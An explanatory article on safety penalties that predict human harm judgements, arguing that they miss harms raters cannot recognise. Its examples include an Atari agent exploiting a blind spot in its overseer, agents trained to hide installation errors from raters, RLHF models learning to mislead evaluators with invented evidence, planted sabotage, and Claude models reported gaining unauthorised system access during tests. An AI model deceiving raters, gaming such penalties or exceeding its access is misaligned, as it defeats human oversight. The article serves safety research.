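# Harms that people cannot recognise as a limit on AI penalties learned from human judgement

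## What is a penalty derived from simulated humans?

A penalty derived from simulated humans is a safeguard for AI systems that act on their own. Developers train one model to predict how harmful people would judge a plan to be, and that prediction counts against the plan when a second AI chooses what to do. The prediction replaces a person who would otherwise have to read every plan. The main objection is that if people would not recognise a harm, an accurate prediction of their judgement will not flag it either. How serious this limit is depends on which harms people miss and whether anything else in the system can compensate.

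### Why a task reward is not enough

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the usual set-up in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. At each step the agent, the AI that acts, takes an action and receives an observation of its surroundings and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but answering emails or running a business comes with no score, so somebody has to supply one. One way is to train a reward model, which learns from people's feedback what they want and then produces the reward in their place.

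An agent gives no weight to anything its reward leaves out. Leike and colleagues list side effects as one resulting problem, because the agent has no incentive to limit effects unrelated to its main objective, even irreversible ones. The problem also occurs outside toy systems. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to security failures and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

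Having a person watch an agent and veto its actions may work well for a single consequential decision, but reinforcement learning takes far too many steps for a person to review them all. An agent may play for weeks of real time before it masters one Atari game, and some training runs last 100 million frames. A reviewer who needed 0.8 seconds per frame would take about two and a half years to review that many without a break. One idea is therefore to have a person review a sample and to train a model to imitate the reviewer on everything else.

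### The penalty formula

Let x be a plan or action that the AI is considering, and R(x) the reward it expects from x. Let p(x) be the output of the penalty model, for instance the predicted probability that people would call x harmful. The AI then chooses the plan that maximises

R(x) − λ·p(x)

Here λ (lambda) is a positive number that the developers pick. It sets how much extra reward a plan needs to offset a given amount of predicted harmfulness. Developers can instead pick a threshold τ (tau) and block x whenever p(x) exceeds τ, however large the reward.

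Suppose an AI has to cut a factory's waste disposal costs. Dumping waste solvent in a river saves the most, so R = 10, but nearly any reviewer would object, so p = 0.9. Paying a licensed contractor gives R = 7 and p = 0.1. With λ = 2, the river plan scores higher, by 8.2 to 6.8. With λ = 5, the contractor scores higher, by 6.5 to 5.5. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh a penalty, whereas a threshold of 0.5 blocks the river plan however much it saves.

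### Imitating a reviewer in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built an early version of this arrangement. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every action they considered catastrophic. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a negative reward. An image-recognition network, the "Blocker", then learned to reproduce the person's decisions from a record of which actions they had blocked and allowed. The Blocker then replaced the person and oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

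The Blocker output a score, and the researchers had to decide how high a score should trigger a block. They cared much more about missed catastrophes than about false alarms, so they started with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stopped many harmless actions, and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. Road Runner was harder, and the agent still died sometimes, but the rate of deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

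An earlier attempt at Road Runner had gone worse. A player who dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where an unskilled agent scores more than on the second, so the agent could gain points by dying. The Blocker mostly prevented these deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a corner at the top of the screen that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training images, and waited there for the Coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. Any person watching would have seen the agent die, so the fault lay in the Blocker's imitation of human judgement, and better data largely repaired it.

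The researchers also tried penalising the agent for catastrophes without blocking them, and it never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because further training wore away what the agent had learned about the bad outcome as it stopped encountering it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Penalising an action in training and blocking it when the agent chooses it are therefore different safeguards, even when both use the same model.

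Training the Pong Blocker also still required human labour. It took about four hours to collect the 120 examples of catastrophes it needed, at a rate of one in every 166 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the same number would have taken 110 days if the agent had already been mostly safe, attempting one catastrophe in every 100,000 observations.

The paper defines a catastrophe as an action that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances. In Pong, the researchers stipulated that moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen was a catastrophe, although it does no damage even within the game. They also kept to catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so that the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. These choices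 were sensible for a first experiment. They also meant that the overseer could mislabel a frame by accident but could not be wrong about what was harmful, because the overseer's judgement was the only standard of harm.

### From screen images to moral judgements

Large language models made it possible to imitate reviewers of a much wider range of actions. In 2020, soon after the language model GPT-3 appeared, a forum post proposed that an AI could poll a simulated human, or a panel of them, about each action it was considering. For example, it could ask whether Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything else in pursuit of a trivial goal. Part of the appeal was that people wouldn't first have to agree on a theory of ethics and write it down. A common worry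 is that an advanced AI might understand what people want and disregard it. The proposal partly addresses this by using the predicted judgement to choose actions, though an agent may still find plans that fool the predictor, as the Road Runner agent did.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested something close to this in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The games suit the purpose because their scoring is indifferent to morals: along expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The predictor was a language model that had learned from short everyday scenarios with moral labels. It adjusted the agent's choices by the rule

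Q′ = Q − γ·1[f > τ]

Q is the agent's estimate of the reward that will follow from an action, and f is the predictor's score for how immoral the action is. The term 1[f > τ] equals 1 when the score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The penalty's strength, γ (gamma), was 10, which was large enough to ban, in effect, any action scoring above the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set τ at 0.39, the value at which the predictor wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable actions in a test set.

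To score the agents, annotators had marked every morally relevant event in the games and rated its severity from 1 to 3. Average immorality per episode, counting harm to others, was 3.13 for the agent without the predictor and 1.90 with it. This is a fall of 39%, although the paper's text gives 64%, which its tables do not support. When the researchers replaced the predictor with an "oracle" that read the annotations directly, immorality dropped to 0.13. Progress in the games hardly changed, with the three agents earning 3.68%, 3.64% and 3.52% of the available points respectively. All three played poorly, so the experiment mostly concerns clumsy wrongs and provides little evidence about elaborate plans.

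### The prediction gap and the judgement gap

The oracle's success could suggest that a good enough predictor would nearly solve the problem, but that depends on whether "harmful" means actual harm or judged harm. Actual harm is the damage a plan does, whether or not anyone notices. A plan has judged harm if human raters, with the information and time they have, call it harmful.

A penalty can therefore be wrong in two ways. The prediction gap is the difference between what the penalty model predicts and what raters would say, and it shrinks with more data and better models. The judgement gap is the difference between what raters would say and what is true, and predicting the raters better does not shrink it.

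Most of the difference between 1.90 and 0.13 is prediction gap. The predictor was poor by present standards, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of moral questions, and its input was only the action, without the surrounding scene. The remaining 0.13 may not involve any error of judgement, since Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to situations the agent could not avoid.

The experiment does not measure the judgement gap, because its oracle is itself human annotation. If the annotators had overlooked a harm, the oracle would not have blocked it and the immorality score would not have counted it. There is no particular reason to think that they overlooked much, since they spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, and the games make the consequences of each action explicit. But they were unusually well placed to judge, because someone reviewing a plan for a factory or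 a power grid has no source code for the world in which the plan will be carried out.

A third plan in the factory example illustrates the judgement gap. The factory could switch to a new solvent, with R = 9, whose breakdown product collects in groundwater and which nobody tests for. Reviewers find this plan as unobjectionable as the contractor, so p = 0.1. It beats the contractor by two points at every value of λ and passes every threshold that the contractor passes. Predicting the reviewers' judgements perfectly would not change this.

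Later work has improved the predictors. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a successor benchmark of 134 text games. Their classifiers recognised morally relevant features of actions with an average accuracy of about 89%. After the agents had finished training, they mixed the classifiers' outputs into the agents' choices. As in the earlier work, the oracle they used for comparison came from annotations. They also dropped training examples on which the annotators disagreed, so the classifiers learned from cases that people found clear.

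### Penalties in current systems

Companies now use related penalties when they train and deploy AI. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. A reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h·s. An answer that clearly violates the safety policy has s = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) takes its safety reward from Qwen-3-Guard, a ready-made classifier. Anthropic now runs a classifier inside some of its higher-risk training environments to catch attempts to break out of them.

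OpenAI's safety score measures how well an answer complies with a written policy, which is not quite the same as predicting how an individual rater would judge it. The people who wrote the policy, rather than the rater, decide what is harmful. If they did not think of a harm, applying their rules faithfully may well miss it.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, includes a successor to the Blocker. In its "auto mode", a language model checks the riskier actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes the model as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". The model applies more than twenty written rules about what to block. In the tests reported there, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and allowed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had correctly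 identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

The classifier did much better than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through the session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped it only about 5% of the time.

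This seems to show that a stand-in can be better than the people it stands in for, but the testers probably lacked attention more than knowledge. A tired person clicking through prompts judges harm differently from a rested engineer with a list of rules, and the classifier came much closer to the engineer. The experiment could not test beyond the engineer's standard, because its designers chose the commands and could not have chosen one whose danger they had failed to notice.

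## Why would a perfect prediction of human ratings still miss harms?

A penalty model is scored in training on how closely its output matches people's ratings, whether or not those ratings are right. The argument that this sets a limit has five steps. A rating, J, is 1 if the rater calls plan x harmful and 0 otherwise, and E[J | x] is the average rating that x would get from the whole pool of raters. An invisible harm is actual harm in a plan that raters score just as they score harmless plans.

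1. Training rewards the model for matching J, so its best possible output for x is E[J | x].
2. Raters can react only to what they see and understand of a plan. Other facts about the plan do not change E[J | x], even if the model has access to them.
3. If raters score two plans alike, both plans therefore get the same penalty, even if one is harmful and the other is not.
4. More data or a larger model brings the penalty closer to E[J | x], but changes nothing about E[J | x] itself.
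5. A perfect penalty model therefore passes invisible harms as often as it passes harmless plans.

The claim about the best output is a standard result in statistics. Suppose training uses the squared error, (J − p(x))². Its average over raters is

E[(J − p(x))² | x] = Var(J | x) + (E[J | x] − p(x))²

The variance measures how much raters disagree about x, and the model cannot change it. The other term is zero only when p(x) = E[J | x]. Log loss, the usual alternative to squared error, has its minimum at the same prediction.

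In the factory example, reviewers had a 10% chance of objecting to the new solvent that contaminates groundwater. A model that outputs 0.1 for that plan has an average squared error of 0.09. A model that correctly predicted the contamination, and therefore output 1, would have an average squared error of 0.90, and training would move its output towards 0.1. Real training may not reach 0.1, even though that output minimises the error.

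Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives a thought experiment about a model that knows more than its rater. One person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The button presses are the training labels. Later the AI makes a plastic strawberry that fools the person at the button. A model that answers "strawberry" then predicts the label correctly but misidentifies the object. If the person once slipped on a banana peel and accidentally pressed the button for a scarf, the most accurate model would also take banana peels into account. A model that understands the world better can predict such mistakes better, so greater ability can make it track strawberries less and the rater's psychology more.

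Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same difficulty in systems that learn their reward from people's ratings. They add to the usual mathematical model a function v, which turns an example into what the rater sees, such as a flat image of a three-dimensional scene. If the image omits something that matters, they call fitting a reward model "problematic", because the example's desirability "cannot be expressed as a function of what the human is shown". In one case, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead. The raters saw only two-dimensional images and could not tell the difference. A more accurate model of those raters would have scored the false grasp just as highly.

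In *human in the counterfactual loop*, an early proposal for acting on predicted feedback, the system consults a person about, say, 0.001% of its decisions and predicts what the person would say about every decision. With a strong predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a failure that human oversight would also have allowed. The proposal presents this as reassuring, and it is for someone who would otherwise have relied on the human overseer, but it does not protect against harms the overseer would miss.

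The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) broadly accepted a version of this claim, but pointed out that a predicted human can do worse than the real one. If a reviewer would raise an important objection in one out of a hundred rounds of review, the most likely response in any single round is no objection, so a system that acts on the most likely response never takes the objection into account. If the rounds are independent, the real reviewer has a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 rounds. A penalty model that outputs probabilities preserves the 1% chance, but applying a threshold of 0.5 discards it.

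### A worked example

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. Raters can recognise the harm in 700 of these, and the other 300 are invisibly harmful. Raters flag 95% of the visible harms and 5% of everything else. A predictor that reproduces every one of their flags gives these results:

| Plans | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly harmful | 700 | 665 | 35 |
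| Invisibly harmful | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Harmless | 9,000 | 450 | 8,550 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,130 | 8,870 |

The predictor predicts every human rating correctly, yet it catches only 680 of the 1,000 harmful plans (665 with visible harms and 15 with invisible harms). Of the 320 it misses, 285 have invisible harms. It catches the 15 by chance, since raters flagged plans with invisible harms at the same rate as harmless plans.

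If the raters' slips are random, a model that outputs the expected rating does slightly better. It gives 0.95 to every visible harm and 0.05 to everything else, so a threshold of 0.5 catches all 700 visible harms and raises no false alarms. Averaging removes the effect of inattention, but the model now misses all 300 plans whose harm the raters cannot recognise.

### The assumption that ratings are right on average

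Raters who cannot recognise a harm share the same mistake, so their error is systematic and averaging their ratings does not remove it. Averaging would work if their mistakes cancelled out. Suppose people rate harm on a scale from 0 to 10 and are too harsh as often, and by as much, as they are too lenient. The average rating then equals the true harm, and a perfect predictor of ratings also detects harm perfectly. According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), most methods for learning from human feedback assume that people are noisy but unbiased in this way. But if a thousand reviewers have never heard of the solvent's breakdown product, averaging their ratings reduces the random error and still misses the harm.

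Some research on side effects states the assumption explicitly. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers tasks such as crossing a room without breaking vases. The robot starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns a penalty from people, who can approve or reject its actions, correct them, or demonstrate safe ones. A classifier generalises their feedback to situations nobody has rated. The robot then weighs the learned penalty against its task reward, much as in the penalty formula.

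The paper assumes that human feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". It also assumes that the true distribution of side effects is "unknown to the agent but known to the human", and it defines side effects as immediate. Under these assumptions, there is no gap between judged harm and actual harm.

This is reasonable for Anand and Saisubramanian's question of when a robot should ask for feedback and in what form, given that answering takes people effort. It also suits harms that anyone can see, such as a broken vase. But the method's efficiency doesn't help much in a case like the solvent, where a robot would quickly learn from the reviewers to treat the plan as safe.

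Other researchers have relaxed part of the assumption. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that human feedback can harm an agent's learning if the agent treats delayed feedback as exact and immediate. An algorithm that allowed for delay succeeded even when the delays didn't follow the pattern it assumed. That solves a timing problem, where a person recognises good and bad actions but responds a few steps late. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) comes closer to the judgement gap, because it warns that an agent's model of a situation may not match that of the person it asks. It also leaves the trade-off between finishing a task and avoiding side effects to users' tolerance, but users can presumably express tolerance only for side effects they know about.

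### What would loosen the limit

A plan with a hidden harm may also have faults that raters can see. Whoever overlooked the groundwater may also have left out the disposal schedule, and reviewers may reject the plan as sloppy. If such faults led raters to flag 40% of the 300 plans with hidden harms instead of 5%, the predictor would catch 785 harmful plans instead of 680, even though no one understood the hidden harms. These plans would no longer count as invisible in the strict sense, since raters would score them worse than harmless ones. The improvement may not last long, because an AI under pressure to avoid the penalty could learn to write a tidier plan that uses the same solvent.

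Raters may also see a warning sign but react too little to it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera watching it. Its plan repeatedly accesses one location in memory, which is the first step towards corrupting the camera. Reviewers notice this but think it implies only a 1% chance of tampering, while the AI's own model implies 49%. A penalty learned from their ratings would give the sign as little weight as they do.

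Averaging ratings may also hide what a few raters know. Suppose one rater in twenty is a groundwater chemist who flags a contaminating plan 95% of the time, while the others flag it 5% of the time, as they would a harmless plan. The average is 9.5%, which is easy to overlook. If developers gave the chemist half of the total weight on plans involving chemicals, the weighted rating would be 50%.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, found that leading methods for learning from human feedback treated all ratings as coming from the same distribution, although people differ in expertise and the same person may know one part of a task better than another. Casper and colleagues likewise object that current techniques model disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority's view prevails. In the projects they cite, agreement between annotators, or between annotators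 and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. Some of the disagreement could come from specialists noticing what others missed, but it could also come from carelessness or different values, and these causes cannot be distinguished from the agreement rates alone.

Hard problems may have no single expert to give more weight to. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. Its method uses a specialist's judgement that an option is wrong, even if they cannot say which option is right. This seems well suited to a penalty, since one serious flaw is enough to make a plan harmful. But it still requires that one of the available specialists can recognise the flaw, and that developers send the plan to that specialist.

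Showing raters more of the plan can also help. A second camera angle would probably have exposed the robot hand's false grasp. Casper and colleagues class this kind of problem as tractable because developers can give raters everything the AI observes, although presenting it understandably may be difficult. But people can still misjudge difficult tasks when they have all the information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would require a method that no longer uses human feedback in the same way. The solvent case involves some of both problems. Reviewers could receive chemical data with the plan, but the data would mean little to someone who did not know how the compound behaves in soil.

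### What would tighten it

The example assumed that raters flag plans with invisible harms as often as harmless ones. If these plans looked better than average, and raters flagged only 1% of them, the predictor would catch 668 harmful plans instead of 680. The change is small, but the count treats all plans as equally likely to be carried out.

An AI that maximises reward will favour the most profitable plans, and leaving out an expensive precaution is one way to make a plan profitable. That is how the new solvent came out ahead in the factory example. The 285 invisible harms that pass make up only 3.2% of all the plans that pass, so an AI choosing at random would seldom pick one. But if they are ten times as common among the most rewarding plans, they make up nearly a third of the plans a reward-maximising AI chooses.

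Learning from human approval can also make errors harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that carry out safety research for people to review. Training on human feedback makes the agents' work look correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike those of human researchers. For instance, an agent might give a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. And because many agents share weights and training data, they may repeat the same mistake across a large body of work.

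Most of this is argument rather than measurement, and it concerns research more than plans for action. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to check. The robot hand is a small example of the same process, because its training produced a behaviour that the raters could not tell from success.

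### Harms that people would condemn if they knew

Raters miss some harms only because they lack a fact. Nearly all the reviewers would presumably reject the solvent if they learned that it contaminates drinking water. Raters would miss other harms even if they knew the facts. Reviewers who thought the people living downstream had no claim to clean water might approve the plan even after reading the laboratory report.

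Let H be the actual harm of a plan, and J* the average rating it would get if raters knew and understood all the relevant facts. The judgement gap then has two parts:

H − E[J | x] = (H − J*) + (J* − E[J | x])

Better information can close the second part, J* − E[J | x], whether it comes from the AI, from an assistant who helps the raters, or from waiting to see what happens. It cannot close H − J*. Closing that part would take different raters, or raters who changed their minds about what matters. To deal with evaluators who hold harmful opinions, Casper and colleagues propose better selection and training, but somebody then has to decide which opinions are harmful. Philosophers also dispute whether H − J* can differ from zero at all, since it cannot if "harmful" means what fully informed people would condemn.

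Ratings alone do not show which part is responsible, because reviewers who have never heard of the contamination approve the same plan as reviewers who do not care about it. In a post on inferring people's goals, Christiano considers a much richer source of evidence, a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would include the reviewers' response to the laboratory report, so it would reveal J*, but it would not show whether that response was a mistake or reflected what the reviewers valued. Christiano regards this problem as wide open even with unlimited computing power, and writes that a perfectly accurate model of people leads to "human mimicry and no farther".

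*Eliciting latent knowledge* is mostly limited to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. This may exclude the question of whether an alien form of life has moral value, because answering it could require concepts that people do not yet have. Christiano and colleagues think the narrower aim may still be enough for safety, because if AI can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

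Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen for its long-term effect, and five years later decides to spend their life making paperclips. Looking back, the person sees nothing wrong with how they reached that decision, although they would probably have objected if someone had described the outcome beforehand. Whether people would condemn a known harm can therefore depend on when they are asked. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing this person with the versions of them who would have seen other advertisements, almost all of whom would think the paperclip future a bad one. The AI would then have to predict what people would have concluded in circumstances that never occurred, and the researchers are unsure whether it could.

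## Which harms do human raters miss, and what happens when AIs are trained on their ratings?

People miss harms for four main reasons. They may not be able to see the relevant fact, or they may see it but be unable to work out what it means. The AI may have affected the judgement they need to recognise the harm. Or the harm may be of a kind that nobody knows about yet. These reasons can overlap, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a second camera angle can show raters a hidden fact, but it won't help them follow a complicated program.

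Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a model's predictions of people's ratings as a reward rather than a penalty. The difference hardly matters for missed harms, because an AI whose behaviour looks better than it is gets either a larger reward or a smaller penalty.

### Facts that raters cannot see

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the person rating its work sees only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an agent learns from such ratings, assuming that raters want the right things and lack only information.

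Let s be everything that happens during one run of the agent, and o the part that the rater sees. The return, G(s), is the total reward the run deserves by the rater's own standards. Since the rater does not know s, they form a belief B(s′ | o), which assigns a probability to each course of events s′ that could lie behind what they see. They then judge the run by its expected return under that belief:

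G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o)·G(s′)

Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons between runs, ordinary RLHF learns exactly this function, apart from a constant that does not affect the agent's choices. The result requires each state to always look the same to the rater, although different states may look alike. The prediction gap is then zero, and any remaining error comes from what the rater could not see.

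Let J be the agent's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. The rater overestimates some runs and underestimates others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, each counting as zero for runs where it does not occur, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues compare the agent that RLHF produces with the agent that would achieve the highest true return. The trained agent shows "deceptive inflation" if its E⁺ is higher and it also looks better to the rater. It shows "overjustification" if its E⁻ is lower but its true return is also lower, because it gives up real performance to convince the rater that it is doing well. A PhD student would do the same by spending an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, which would keep the supervisor well informed but leave no time to plan the next step.

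The paper's main theorem covers cases where RLHF selects an agent that is not truly the best and would not have selected one that is. The selected agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Compared with the best agent, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation because the agent also looks better, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification because the agent also does worse.

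In the simplest example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can install CUDA in the normal way, which records any error in the log, or add a few characters to the command to suppress error messages. Suppose a hidden failure loses 1 point more than an open one, because the rater would rather know. If the log ends after the driver, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed installation. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

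In case A, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the rater's suspicion is 50%. In case B, the chance is 10% and the suspicion 90%. The paper's formulas give these average returns:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True, case A | Apparent, case A | True, case B | Apparent, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
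| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In case A, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. When the installation succeeds, the rater sees a run worth 11 points. When it fails, the rater sees a log that ends early, and thinks a harmless stop, worth 1 point, and a hidden failure, worth −5, are equally likely. The expected score is −2, whereas an open failure would have scored −4. The agent gains from hiding errors even though the rater already suspects that a silent log may conceal one. Logging errors would score higher only if the rater put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

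In case B, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the rater would take the agent's silence for a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt the installation openly. The agent loses an average of 3.5 points to show that it is hiding nothing. The rater's greater suspicion has removed the deceptive inflation but caused overjustification.

Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of simulated raters, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicts. The researchers then gave the learning algorithm an exact description of how the rater forms beliefs. Across this example and a similar one, the agent chose the best action in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. In case A, the agent still hid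 errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two kinds of success from the ratings. The learned reward can therefore be far too high for the kind with suppressed errors. Even an exact description of a rater's blind spot does not always allow the algorithm to recover the missing information.

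The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much damage it does. It also depends on the rater's beliefs lagging behind the agent's behaviour. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. In case A, they would know that the agent always hides errors and would treat every silent log as a failure. Few raters know an agent that well, particularly while training is still changing it. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic, since real people are less consistent than the modelled rater.

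### Flaws that are in view but hard to find

Reviewers can overlook a flaw even when they can see every line of a program or every step of a research paper. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, and people missed security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced.

A flaw in an AI's work may be accidental, or the AI may have planted it, as it might if it had developed aims its developers did not intend. The reviewer sees the same work in either case and gives it the same rating. But an AI that plants a flaw can choose the one reviewers are least likely to find, while some accidental errors are easy to spot. Developers who measure how often reviewers catch ordinary mistakes will therefore probably overestimate how often they would catch sabotage.

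Training on ratings could have a similar effect without any intention to deceive. When a rater approves a wrong answer, training reinforces whatever made it convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect with real people and two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

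For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's ratings.

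People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

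| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

People approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues call a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts a "false positive". For a penalty model that detects harm, the equivalent error is a missed harm, not a false alarm.

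After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on a few tests of their own, and the incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's program.

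The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, did worse when judging the trained model's outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the reward was responsible for much of the effect.

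The reading results probably reflect both the difficulty of the task and a lack of time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so most raters would have left much of the story unread. The programming results are better evidence about flaws that people miss in material they have read, because a reviewer can read a short program several times in ten minutes.

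Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could catch wrong programs that people accept. An earlier probe had scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. The score measures how reliably a detector ranks bad examples above good ones, and guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method and applied it to their own programming model, where it did little better than guessing.

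They conclude that a detector for deliberately planted deception may not work on the misleading outputs that ordinary training produces. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the probe failed because there was nothing for it to find. A small model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong.

### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment

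Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the training code may have caused much of the effect. When they repeated the training on the reading task, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

The code turned out to cut off the stories after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to check the remaining text, which it classified as insufficient to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training could seldom find the right answer and gained little from doing so, so persuasion was the main way to increase its reward.

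Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy hardly rose above chance. The missing text therefore explains most but not all of the failure to learn, because even without it, the newer model no longer lost accuracy as its reward increased. They did not test whether the model or the reasoning step caused this difference.

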